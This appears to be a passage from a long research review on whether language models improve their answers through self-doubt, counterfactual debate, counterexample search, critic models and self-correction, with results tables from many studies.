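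Asking for a long list can also backfire. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, in *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), asked people to list either two or ten ways a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas could have ended differently. People asked for ten found it hard to think of that many, and they saw the real outcome as more inevitable than people asked for two did. Texas Wesleyan University's *Decision-Making* describes the same effect in judgments of personality. People who had to recall twelve examples of their own assertive behavior rated themselves as less assertive than people who had to recall six. Those asked for twelve seem to have taken the difficulty of finding examples as a sign that there weren't many.

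### Which explanations could apply to a model

One-sided search is the explanation most likely to apply to language models too. Chain-of-verification's results show that a model can fail to use a fact it has stored when writing a draft, so asking for contrary evidence could bring out other unused facts. The arithmetic of averaging also applies to a model's estimates if their errors differ, but its second answer may just repeat the error in its first.

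Long lists backfire on people because of how hard the task feels, and models have no obvious equivalent, although a long list of weak objections could still mislead a model in other ways. The premortem works partly by giving employees permission to voice doubts in front of a boss, which is irrelevant to a model working alone. The fault-tree effect might well apply to models, since the prompt for the final ruling usually contains the listed faults but not the missing ones, but an experiment on people can't establish that.

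Koriat and colleagues showed that extra writing alone didn't help people, but a model often becomes more accurate just by writing more before it answers. A fair test must therefore have the model write the same amount whether it names reasons against an answer or doubts it in general.

Product on Purpose publishes ready-made instructions for AI agents, including a premortem prompt. The prompt includes a notice that all the evidence on premortems comes from people and that no study has examined a premortem run by or with an AI agent.

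### "Could you be wrong?"

Hills (2025), in *Could you be wrong*, took the idea from the human studies and tried it on ChatGPT (GPT-4o). After the model answered, Hills asked it, "could you be wrong?" The model often replied by naming a fault, though the question didn't mention one.

In one case, the model had to assign the name Sara or John to each word in a list. It gave "home" and "children" to Sara and "salary" and "career" to John, and after the follow-up question it identified the gender stereotype. In another, it answered a multiple-choice question about a disease of the Glianorex, an organ that researchers had invented to test whether models recognize the limits of their knowledge. When challenged, it noted that the disease appeared to be fictional. The last case was about the claim that too much choice makes people less likely to choose or less satisfied. The model's first reply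 left out the evidence against this claim, including an analysis of 50 experiments that found an average effect close to zero. Its second reply mentioned the controversy.

Hills ran each case more than ten times with consistent results, and found similar behavior in Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. This shows that the models could produce relevant criticism they hadn't volunteered. But this was a demonstration without accuracy measurements or a comparison group, and the first reply in all three cases was flawed. A model that answers "Yes, I could be wrong" to everything would do equally well in these cases, so a proper test would also need cases where the first reply was right.

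### Justifying every possible answer

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Think Twice Before Trusting*, had a model write a justification for each possible answer to a question, including answers it hadn't chosen. In a second prompt, the model saw all the justifications and gave the most likely answers with their probabilities. The probability it gave its original answer became a trust score. The method doesn't change the answer, so like the early human studies, it is about confidence.

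The researchers tested GPT-3.5 on six sets of questions. They measured how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones by calculating the chance that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one. Random scores would give 50%.

| Task | Asking whether the answer is true | Best rival method | Think Twice, with ordinary reasoning instead of justifications | Think Twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
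| Film reviews (IMDB) | 80.1 | 87.7 | 72.4 | 87.9 |
| Product reviews (Flipkart) | 54.5 | 79.5 | 76.6 | 81.3 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 55.4 | 69.0 | 67.1 | 77.9 |
| The same, with misleading wording (HANS) | 60.8 | 71.9 | 53.7 | 69.9 |
| Everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) | 62.5 | 81.8 | 78.7 | 83.5 |
| Everyday physical tasks (PIQA) | 71.9 | 87.9 | 81.3 | 83.4 |

Think Twice did better on every task than asking whether an answer is true, which is a general form of doubt. A more informative comparison replaces the justifications with the same number of ordinary step-by-step solutions. This lowered the score by about nine points on average, so the gain didn't come only from having more text to read. But ordinary solutions aren't doubts, and most of them probably argued for the answer the model already preferred. The comparison therefore shows that considering the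 case for other answers helps, but it doesn't test whether specific criticism works better than general criticism.

Think Twice also scored below the best competing method on two tasks, both times a method that varied the wording of the prompt and used no justifications. Its results depended heavily on the order of the justifications. On film reviews, the score dropped from 87.9 to 75.9 when Li and colleagues stopped shuffling the justifications and averaging the results. With another model, GLM-4, Think Twice scored 72.5 on CommonsenseQA, compared with 83.1 for repeatedly sampling step-by-step solutions and checking how often they agreed.

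A justification for a rival answer also isn't a failure hypothesis, since it needn't name any fault in the original.

### Debating from assigned stances

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Debating with Preset Stances for Hallucination Elimination of LLMs*, added an attack on each justification and let the result change the answer. One copy of the model must defend each possible answer, whether or not it is right. A critic tries to persuade the defender that its answer is wrong, the defender replies, and a judge reads all the debates and picks an answer. Like Think Twice, the method uses only prompts, whereas Self-Disagreement training changes the model itself.

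On GPT-3.5, the method came out ahead of every rival on all five tests. These are the results for CommonsenseQA, together with the amount of text each method used, in tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

| Method | Tokens per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One step-by-step answer | 103 | 74.7% |
| Self-reflection (general review of its own answer) | 768 | 75.7% |
| Vote over seven answers | 723 | 77.3% |
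| Ordinary debate between copies | 2,767 | 77.0% |
| Counterfactual Debating | 2,468 | 79.3% |

Counterfactual Debating beat voting by two points, or six questions out of 300, but used more than three times as much text. This result doesn't show how a vote over 24 answers would have done. Ordinary debate is a fairer comparison because it used slightly more text than Counterfactual Debating, and it got seven fewer questions right. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems without listed answers, the model first generated candidate answers. Counterfactual Debating reached 83.0%, compared with 81.7% for voting.

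Another experiment kept the justifications but varied the step that followed. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy was 75.0% when the judge was given only the justifications, about the same as with a single step-by-step answer. It was 76.0% with general self-reflection on each justification and 79.3% with the full debate. The debate also beat self-reflection by 4.7 points on CosmosQA, a reading test, and by 7.5 points on a fact-checking test. Arguing for every answer wasn't enough to improve accuracy, and targeted criticism worked better than general review. However, Fang and colleagues didn't report whether the debate and self-reflection used equal amounts of text, and the debate also gave each defender a chance to reply.

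On the fact-checking questions, defenders of the wrong answer abandoned it after one round in more than 34% of cases, about ten percentage points more often than defenders of the right one. That difference helps the judge, but roughly a quarter of the defenders of right answers also abandoned them, despite an instruction to hold their position. Accuracy fell as the researchers added rounds of debate, and also as they added wrong answers for the model to defend. This resembles the finding in people that ten counterarguments can be worse than two, but Fang and colleagues think the extra wrong answers confused the model.

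### The missing comparison at equal cost

None of these experiments compares asking a model to doubt an answer in general with asking it for specific ways the answer could be wrong, using the same answers and the same text limit for both. Such a test may exist, but not in the closest work from 2025 and 2026. For example, the two checkers that Samanta and colleagues compared also differed in whether they could see the solution.

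*HEART* (Pinto, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of general doubt. Models revised wrong answers after prompts that expressed emotions such as fear or surprise but never named a fault. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 56.9% with these prompts and 46.1% with ordinary requests to reflect. A checker with the right answers stopped the process as soon as the model gave one, so the experiment couldn't measure how often needless doubt makes models abandon right answers.

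The wording of a general doubt can thus shift the result by more than ten points, which is more than Counterfactual Debating gained over self-reflection on any of its tests. If an experiment uses only one general prompt, poor wording could make general doubt look weaker than it is. A fair comparison would need several general prompts, a mix of right and wrong first answers, and a third condition in which the model uses the same amount of text to make fresh attempts and the answer is chosen by vote.

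## Do models find the real faults, and do they invent others?

Listing specific faults helps only if the list includes the real one, and a list padded with invented faults may do more harm than good. Missed faults are easiest to measure in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check whether a proposed counterexample works. Much of the evidence on invented faults comes from code review, where someone has to read each comment and decide whether it's right.

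### Breaking wrong programs

In early 2025, Sinha and colleagues released REFUTE, a set of 324 programs that give wrong answers on some inputs. Contestants had submitted them to Codeforces, a programming competition website. The model is given the problem, the input limits and the faulty program, and writes a script that prints an input on which the program should fail. The model succeeds if this input is within the limits and the faulty program's output differs from a correct program's.

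The researchers wanted faults that are hard to find, so they gave priority to programs that had passed all the organizers' tests before another contestant broke them, and they removed 58 programs that failed on random inputs. The typical program in the final set had passed 17 tests before it failed one.

| Model | Problems it should be able to solve | Programs it broke | Programs it broke when shown a correct solution |
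|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | 48.7% | 8.6% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.0% | 5.8% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.8% | 2.4% | 3.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.6% | 4.6% | 2.2% |

Worked examples in the prompt raised o3-mini's score to 8.9%, the best result without a correct solution. The ability to solve the problems is an estimate and not a measurement. It comes from the formula that Codeforces uses for its ratings, which gives a model with rating *r* this chance of solving a problem with rating *p*:

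1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*p* − *r*)/400))

The researchers' choice of programs also explains some of the gap between solving and breaking, but not all of it. Even if o3-mini had broken all 58 programs they removed, it would still have broken less than a quarter of the enlarged set.

Seeing a correct solution barely helped the models, but they did better when a correct program checked the results of a random search. Contestants often generate many random inputs to find one that breaks a program. When the researchers told the models to do this, each model also had to write a slow but simple solution to compare against. About 35% of the attempts ended with an input that wasn't a counterexample, mostly because the model's simple solution was wrong. With a correct program making the comparison, DeepSeek-V3's score rose from 4.0% to 15.1% and DeepSeek-R1's from 4.0% to 9.9%, so part of the difficulty was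 knowing the right output.

Newer models do much better at similar tasks. In *CodeHacker* (2026), DeepSeek V3.2 broke 23.76% of wrong programs when it answered without reasoning first. With reasoning, it broke 2.7 times as many, which works out to about 64%. The programs weren't the ones in REFUTE, so the scores aren't comparable, but the gain from reasoning may explain much of the progress since 2025.

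### Counterexamples to mathematical claims

Ready-made false theorems are far rarer than wrong programs, so two projects from 2026 made their own by dropping a condition from a true theorem. For example, "every prime number greater than 2 is odd" is true, but without "greater than 2" it is false, because 2 is prime and even. Dropping a condition doesn't always make a theorem false, since the condition may not have been needed.

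Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Disprove*, made about 575,000 candidate claims by dropping a condition from theorems, and trained models to refute them. For example, dropping "greater than 2" from "every prime greater than 2 is odd" gives a false claim, with 2 as the counterexample. One model proposes a counterexample and a second writes a proof that it works. Lean, a proof checker, then tests the proof. Early in training, most attempts at hard claims fail, so the models have little to learn from. The researchers therefore gave partial credit, using the fact that any counterexample must violate the dropped condition, since otherwise the original theorem would apply to it. First-try success on held-out claims reached about 49% with partial credit, compared with 43% without it.

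Li and colleagues then tested the trained models on 1,058 claims from textbooks of counterexamples. The models refuted 222 on the first try, while the best competing model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, refuted 127 and DeepSeek-R1 refuted 61. Li and colleagues report counts rather than percentages because another model translated the claims into Lean and made some errors. When a model failed to refute a claim, it may still have found a counterexample but failed to write the proof.

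Another of their tests is closer to what a checker does. Its 3,000 items come from steps in machine-written proofs, and refuting a step shows that the reasoning went wrong there. The trained models refuted 213 items, and the best rival refuted 144. Some of the steps may have no counterexample, so the share of faulty steps they caught could be higher than the share of all 3,000 items they refuted.

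*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for a proof by pairing each claim with a short program that checks whether a proposed counterexample meets every remaining condition and makes the conclusion false. Six commercial models from the DeepSeek and Gemini families refuted between 42% and 58% of 201 false claims in undergraduate algebra and analysis on the first try. With eight tries, the best result was 77%.

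Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the checking programs. One of the researchers reviewed 177 of the programs' decisions by hand and found that 173 were right. A bigger concern is that the test includes only claims for which Gemini 3.1 Pro had already found a working counterexample. It therefore leaves out false claims that this model couldn't refute, and scores on a fuller range of claims would probably be lower.

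### Choosing a test that could refute a guess

In these tests, the model is told to find a fault. A checker that isn't told whether a fault exists has to decide how hard to test an answer that looks right. Psychologists have studied this decision with a rule-discovery game that Peter Wason introduced in 1960.

Wason told players that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule. They tried to work out the rule by proposing other sets of three numbers and hearing whether each one fit. A typical first guess is "even numbers going up by two", which a player might test with 8, 10, 12. Those numbers fit, but the hidden rule is only that the numbers increase, so the guess is wrong and the test couldn't have revealed it. Trying 1, 2, 3 would have shown the mistake, because those numbers fit the rule but not the guess. Only 6 of Wason's 29 players were right the first time they announced a rule.

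Testing numbers that don't fit the guess isn't always the better choice. If the guess were "increasing numbers" and the hidden rule were "even numbers going up by two", then 1, 2, 3 would fit the guess but not the rule, and the answer "no" would refute the guess. Testing numbers that don't fit is essential only when the guess is too narrow.

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, had language models play 80 such games with up to 45 tests each. In all eleven setups, five without reasoning and six with it, most tests fit the model's current guess, and between 12% and 42% did not. The models found the rule in 6% of games at the low end, for a small Qwen model without reasoning, and 73% at the high end, for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

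They also tried two instructions that had helped people. One, called Think-in-Opposites, tells the model to pick a property of its last test and choose new numbers with the opposite property. After an increasing set, it might try a decreasing one. The other, Dual-Goal, asks for two rules at once, one for the sets that fit and one for those that don't. These are the averages across models:

| Models | Instruction | Games solved | Tests that broke the guess, per test that fit it |
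|---|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | Standard | 42% | 0.30 |
| With reasoning | Think-in-Opposites | 55% | 0.46 |
| With reasoning | Dual-Goal | 57% | 0.65 |
| Without reasoning | Standard | 19% | 0.44 |
| Without reasoning | Think-in-Opposites | 25% | 0.50 |
| Without reasoning | Dual-Goal | 13% | 0.46 |

Both instructions clearly helped the reasoning models, but Dual-Goal made the other models slightly worse. The gains don't seem to come just from writing more, since Qwen3-14B solved 58% of the games with Dual-Goal, up from 34%, while writing about as much per turn (1,192 tokens, compared with 1,179 before). This comparison avoids one weakness of the debate experiments, which didn't control for the amount of text. However, Jhaveri and colleagues didn't test an instruction to be generally careful, so the result can't show that seeking refutation works better than general doubt.

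Among reasoning models, and among the others, those that tried to break their guesses more often tended to solve more games. But under standard instructions, reasoning models solved more than twice as many games as the others, even though they chose fewer tests that could break a narrow guess. Reasoning must have helped them in some other way, perhaps by letting them make better use of the answers. The scoring was also generous, because a game counted as solved if any of the model's guesses was right, even if the model later abandoned that guess.

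Think-in-Opposites also helped in a different game, in which models had to work out which objects switch on a machine. It raised the average success rate of five reasoning models from 52% to 62%. The researchers then trained two Qwen models on games the models had played with the instruction, so that they would behave this way without it. After training, the smaller model was better at finding the right answer to a competition mathematics problem within five more tries when told that an answer was wrong. Its success rate rose from 33% to 60% on one test. The larger model's gains could have been due to chance.

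*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaced the numbers with words. A game might begin with a bat, a seabird and a tarsier when the hidden rule is "animals". Models tend to start with a narrower guess, such as "vertebrates", and they can only find out that it's wrong by trying animals that aren't vertebrates, such as three insects.

Across 100 games, most models without reasoning chose tests that fit their guess 66% to 82% of the time. For three models that reason first, the share was 39% (GPT-5-Mini), 27% (GPT-5.2-Chat) and 24% (GPT-OSS-20B). GPT-5.2-Chat solved the most games, 75%, compared with 41% for the best model without reasoning. Two small reasoning models solved fewer games than every model without reasoning, and one of them, GPT-5-Nano, solved 12%. Across all twelve models, those that tried harder to refute their guesses generally solved more games.

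After refuting a wrong guess, the model still needed a better one. In failed games, models often proposed rules about spelling, such as "all items start with the letter a". GPT-5.2-Chat made at least one such guess in 92% of the games it lost. A checker could fail in a similar way if it correctly detects that an answer is wrong but looks for the fault in the wrong place.

### Refuting claims that are true

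REFUTE and the collections of false theorems contain no correct work, so they can't measure how often a checker rejects something that is right. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) points out the same problem in UOJ-Bench, a benchmark that asks models to find faults in 1,525 programs. Every program is faulty, so a checker could get every verdict right by rejecting them all without reading them. The paper's replacement benchmark has 900 programs, some correct and some wrong, and the wrong ones range from almost correct to failing most tests.

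How far a checker's reports can be trusted depends partly on how much of the work it checks is faulty. Suppose a checker flags 80% of faulty programs and 10% of sound ones. If half of 1,000 programs are faulty, it raises 400 real alarms and 50 false ones, so its precision (the share of alarms that are real) is 89%. If only 50 are faulty, the same checker raises 40 real alarms and 95 false ones, and its precision drops to 30%. This problem will become more common as solvers make fewer errors.

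Training can make false alarms much worse. Zouak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to imitate 1,000 correct refutations, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and a program rewards the good ones. Besides the 201 false claims, they tested it on 347 true theorems, using both the training prompt and a plain question about whether the theorem was true.

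| Training | False claims refuted | True theorems recognized, training prompt | True theorems recognized, plain question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 27% | 36% |
| Imitation | 35% | 0% | 21% |
| Then rewards with partial credit | 50% | 34% | 73% |
| Then rewards for the result only | 50% | 65% | 84% |

After imitation training, the model called 70% of the true theorems false when asked the plain question. Before training, the figure was 2.6%, mainly because the model usually ran out of space before giving a verdict. One of the true theorems says that under certain conditions, the limit of a sequence of continuous functions is also continuous. The trained model tried to refute it with the sequence *x*, *x*², *x*³ and so on, a famous example of continuous functions whose limit has a jump. But this sequence doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, so it isn't a counterexample.

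The two kinds of reward produced models that refuted false claims equally well but treated true ones very differently. With partial credit, a bad counterexample that met some of the conditions earned a small reward, while declining to give one earned a penalty, so it was always worth guessing. When only the result counted, a bad counterexample earned no more than declining, and the model learned to decline more often. Li and colleagues used a different kind of partial credit, but their tests had no separate set of true theorems that could have shown whether it had the same side effect.

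False alarms can also come from an unreliable test. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) turns a model's written solution into a program, changes the question, and compares the program's answer with the model's own answer to the new question. If the two agree, the solution is probably sound, since they are unlikely to match by accident. If they disagree, the solution may be wrong, or the model may have answered the new question incorrectly. Such errors were common, as the model got only 28.6% of the changed questions right.

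A refutation was only 1.84 times as likely for a wrong solution as for a correct one. Of the 847 solutions that the researchers could test this way, 68% were wrong, so a refutation would raise the chance that a solution was wrong to only about 80%. A match was much more informative, because roughly 22% of correct solutions had one, compared with 2% of wrong ones. The researchers therefore counted matches in a solution's favor but did not count mismatches against it. They also decided not to have the model retry after a mismatch, since retries ruined about three quarters of correct solutions.

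### Critiques that help people find flaws

A checker can be useful even if many of its objections are wrong, when a person reads the list before anything changes. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), people looked for flaws in short summaries, some with eight model-written critiques and others alone. Some summaries contained a flaw that their human writers had planted and tried to hide. People with the critiques found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for people without them.

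The models' help could also have led people to accept bogus objections, but that doesn't seem to have happened much. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the objections valid when people had help and 73% when they didn't. With help, the number of valid objections per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, and people took only slightly longer.

Saunders and colleagues also found that models were often better at judging whether an answer had a flaw than at writing a critique that pointed it out, a sign that they detected some flaws they didn't put into words. This gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. The models predate ChatGPT, but the finding still suggests asking a checker for an overall verdict along with its list. If the verdict is that the claim is doubtful but none of the listed objections is convincing, the list may be missing a flaw.

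At OpenAI, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues applied the idea to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They trained CriticGPT, a model in the GPT-4 family, to comment on specific passages of code. They paid people to plant subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, describe each bug, and rank several critiques of the altered code. They then trained a second model to predict these rankings, and trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the second model would rate highly.

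Deliberate errors can be unrealistically easy to catch, as Cohen and colleagues found with false trivia claims. The researchers in this study tried to avoid that by asking people to check that an existing critic missed each planted bug at least once in three tries. These bugs were harder for people to find than the natural ones, though someone had already noticed each of the natural bugs.

CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than the human reviewers, who typically had five years of experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred critiques written by models to those written by people 63% of the time. But both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did, though CriticGPT did so less often than ChatGPT. OpenAI reports that people who started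 from CriticGPT's comments and could delete or edit them wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone and invented fewer problems than the model alone.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a person had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When the critic reported a problem, a reviewer looked at the answer again alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem made the answer substantially worse. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. The critic found many errors that people had missed, but about three quarters of its reports on these answers were false or not very important.

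Longer lists were more likely to include both the real bug and invented ones. To control this trade, the researchers had CriticGPT generate 28 possible critiques of each piece of code and then chose the one with the highest total:

predicted rating + *m* × number of comments

Raising *m* favors longer critiques, which miss fewer bugs but invent more of them. The researchers tried four settings, whose critiques averaged two to five comments. They couldn't determine which setting was best for training other models, because they would have had to repeat the whole training process at each one.

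### Why a noisy reviewer stops being read

CriticGPT saw short pieces of code in isolation. By late 2025, OpenAI had a successor that could open the rest of a project and run its code, and it was automatically reviewing every change the company's programmers submitted. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they deliberately let it miss some real faults in exchange for fewer false alarms. They weigh each comment like this:

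*p* × *S* − *V* − (1 − *p*) × *F*

Here *p* is the chance that the comment is right, *S* is what a correct comment saves, *V* is the cost of checking it, and *F* is the extra damage from a false alarm. A comment is worth making if the total is above zero, which means that:

*p* > (*V* + *F*) ÷ (*S* + *F*)

Suppose checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20 because someone starts changing code that works. If catching the fault would save an hour, the reviewer should comment when the comment has more than a 37.5% chance of being right. If it would save only 12 minutes, that chance needs to be about 94%. The more serious the fault, the less certain the reviewer needs to be before raising it. Some comments, such as a note about a typo in a private notebook, save less time than they take to read, so they aren't worth making even when they are certain to be right.

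The calculation also explains why people stop reading the comments. If only one comment in ten points to a real fault and each takes 10 minutes to check, a programmer spends 100 minutes for every real fault. Someone with a deadline will soon skim the comments or turn the reviewer off, and will then miss the real faults too. A reviewer with excellent recall in a laboratory test may therefore catch almost nothing in use.

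When OpenAI's reviewer comments on the company's own code, programmers change the code 52.7% of the time. This rate is at best a rough measure of precision, because people sometimes make a harmless change to satisfy a reviewer and sometimes ignore a real fault. On code that OpenAI's Codex model wrote entirely by itself, the reviewer commented on 36% of the changes, and 46% of those comments led to a revision, compared with 53% of comments on human-written code. Trębacz and colleagues consider these rates similar enough to suggest that the reviewer still works on code from the same underlying model, though they caution that the two sets of changes may differ in other ways.

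A reviewer can raise fewer false alarms without missing more faults. Giving GPT-5 access to the whole project and letting it run code helped it catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms. More computation mostly reduced false alarms, since even a small amount was enough to find many of the serious faults that people had already confirmed. For a given reviewer, though, catching more faults still means raising more false alarms, and users can adjust the balance with instructions that range from reporting only critical faults to sharing as many findings as possible.

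The best setting also depends on who deals with the alarms. When a checker grades a model's code during training, no programmer has to read its objections, and Trębacz and colleagues accept more false alarms to catch more errors. They keep that checker separate from the one that people use. They also worry that programmers may treat a review with no comments as proof that the code is safe. If a reviewer leaves out its less certain objections, a review with no comments gives less assurance, because some of the omitted objections may be correct.

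## Does a second look by the same model make its answers more accurate?

A review can repair a wrong answer or spoil a right one. Whether it makes a model more accurate overall depends on how often each of these happens and on how many answers were right to begin with. Suppose that a share *a* of the first answers is right, that the review spoils a share *f* of the right answers, and that it repairs a share *g* of the wrong ones. Then:

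accuracy after review = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*g*

If a review spoils 3% of right answers (*f*) and repairs 20% of wrong ones (*g*), it raises a model's accuracy from 50% to 58.5% but lowers a better model's from 90% to 89.3%. The better model has nine right answers that the review could spoil for every wrong one it could repair. The review leaves accuracy unchanged when the model's initial accuracy, *a*, equals *g* ÷ (*f* + *g*), which is 87% here. The 84% threshold for chain-of-verification with Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes from the same formula.

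These rates differ between tasks and change as models improve. A solver that makes fewer errors probably makes subtler ones, which are harder to repair. A second look spoils a right answer only if the checker flags an error that isn't there and the solver changes its answer in response, and it repairs a wrong answer only if the checker detects the error and the solver finds the right answer. Much of the research on self-correction investigates which of these steps fails.

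### Reviews that lowered accuracy

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer for problems, and then answer again with the review in view. The models had no documents, tools or other outside help. These are the percentages of right answers on GSM8K (school mathematics) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge):

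| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Llama 2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| Llama 2 70B, CommonsenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

Accuracy fell in every row. In one example, GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that someone who eats two yogurts a day, at $5 for four, spends $75 over 30 days. When asked to find problems with this answer, it wrongly reported a mistake in the calculation. CommonsenseQA's wrong options often have some connection to the question, so a model asked to find problems with its choice can easily switch to another. The GPT-4 and Llama figures come from 200 questions per test, so drops of two or three points could be due to chance, but Llama's drops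 are far too large for chance to explain.

Huang and colleagues also repeated earlier experiments in which this kind of review had seemed to work. Those experiments used the correct answers, which someone with a real question doesn't have, to decide when to stop. The model therefore never revised an answer that was already right, so *f* is zero in the formula and accuracy can't fall. Under these conditions, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. The questions also have only five options, so a model that keeps changing its wrong answers will sometimes pick the right one by luck. The HEART experiments with emotional prompts also used the correct answers to decide when to stop.

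### Which earlier gains hold up

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed research published up to May 2024 and found that several well-known results had an unfair advantage:

| Method | What it tried to improve | What inflated the gain |
|---|---|---|
| RCI | Tasks on a computer | The correct answers decided when to stop |
| Reflexion | Answers to HotpotQA questions | The feedback revealed whether the answer was correct |
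| Constitutional AI revisions | Harmful replies | The first prompt didn't ask for a harmless reply |
| Self-Refine | Mathematics, code and dialogue | The first prompt had weak or wrong instructions or examples |

The less obvious problem is a first prompt that leaves out part of the task. If the review prompt includes the missing part, the second answer improves because the model now has the full instructions. Huang and colleagues showed this with a Self-Refine task, writing a passage that uses all of 20 to 30 given concepts. The original prompt didn't clearly say that the model had to use every concept. GPT-3.5's first attempts covered 53.0% of the concepts, and reviewing them raised this to 61.1%. When the researchers added a sentence asking for all of the concepts, the first attempts covered 81.8%, and the same review lowered this to 75.1%.

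Kamoi and colleagues concluded that no major study had shown, under fair conditions, that a model could correct itself on general tasks using only prompts. They made an exception for tasks whose answers split into parts that are easier to check than to produce, such as the lists of politicians in chain-of-verification. They also distinguished two claims that papers often confuse: that a review improves on the model's best first answer, and that it beats other methods that use as much computation.

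### The case for self-correction

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, blame the earlier failures partly on the prompts, because asking a model to "find problems" implies that there are some. In their example, a model is asked where you can find a snake in tall grass and correctly picks "field". When told to find problems with its answer, it notes that snakes also live in forests and switches to "tropical forest". When asked instead to verify whether its answer was the most appropriate one, it keeps "field".

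They compared three wordings on six sets of questions. They also set the temperature, which controls how much randomness there is in the model's choice of words, to zero. These are the average percentages of right answers:

| Model | First answer | Told to find problems | Asked whether the answer is correct or incorrect | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.8 | 69.1 | 73.5 | 75.9 |
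| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.1 | 80.5 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.2 | 56.0 | 55.8 | 56.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8 | 62.1 | 71.8 | 74.8 |

The wording shifted Llama's accuracy by almost 13 points. But even the neutral wording improved on the first answers by only about one point.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both tested the same version of GPT-4 Turbo at a temperature of zero. When Huang and colleagues asked it to verify its answer and explain, its accuracy went from 91.5% to 91.0% on GSM8K and from 84.0% to 81.5% on CommonsenseQA. With the neutral wording that Liu and colleagues used, it went from 94.5% to 95.0% on GSM8K and from 84.1% to 84.6% on CommonsenseQA. A sensibly worded review therefore made little difference to this model's accuracy. Huang and colleagues' request was also neutrally worded, but Llama 2's accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell from 64% to 24% with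 it.

Some of the larger gains that Liu and colleagues report are hard to interpret. GPT-3.5 rose from 31% to 47% on HotpotQA after review, but fell from 26% to 25% in Huang and colleagues' experiments. The two versions of the test probably weren't equally hard, because GPT-4 Turbo's first answers scored 88% on one and GPT-4's scored 49% on the other. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-14B rose from 74.5% to 88.6% after review. But Wu and Yao (2025), in *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch*, got 90.9% from a model of the same family and size with ordinary step-by-step prompting, so the review probably made up for poor first answers.

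Huang and colleagues ask why a model that can correct an answer didn't give the right one in the first place. Liu and colleagues reply that models sometimes answer wrongly despite having the relevant knowledge, and that a review, like step-by-step reasoning, gives them more text to work from. Chain-of-verification's results support this for facts. If that is how a review helps, the model should write its reasons before its verdict. On CommonsenseQA, GPT-3.5 scored 76.5% with the reasons first and 76.0% with the verdict first, a difference of only about six questions.

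### Finding an error and repairing it

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested separately whether models can find mistakes and whether they can correct them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of task, such as sorting words alphabetically or tracking objects as people swap them. For four of the tasks, people with no special expertise marked the first mistake in each solution, and they agreed almost perfectly. GPT-4, the best model, correctly identified the step with the first mistake, or reported that there was none, only 53% of the time.

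When the models judged every step separately instead of the whole solution at once, they wrongly flagged many more of the sound solutions. Tyen and colleagues suspect that each extra judgment adds another chance of a false alarm. For example, a checker that wrongly flags 5% of sound steps at random will find fault with about 40% of sound ten-step solutions. Checking a claim against a long list of failure hypotheses carries the same risk.

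To test repair, the researchers threw away each solution from the marked first mistake onwards, had PaLM 2 write a different step there, and let it finish. For comparison, they did the same from a randomly chosen location. The last two columns apply the break-even formula to their results to give the accuracy above which a model would lose more right answers than it gained.

| Task | Right answers spoiled, true location | Wrong answers repaired, true location | Break-even, true location | Break-even, random location |
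|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 11.1% | 23.5% | 68% | 43% |
| Tracking objects | 6.7% | 43.9% | 87% | 75% |
| Logical deduction | 11.4% | 36.9% | 76% | 62% |
| Arithmetic | 0% | 18.0% | None | 54% |
| Matching brackets | 6.8% | 18.1% | 73% | 24% |

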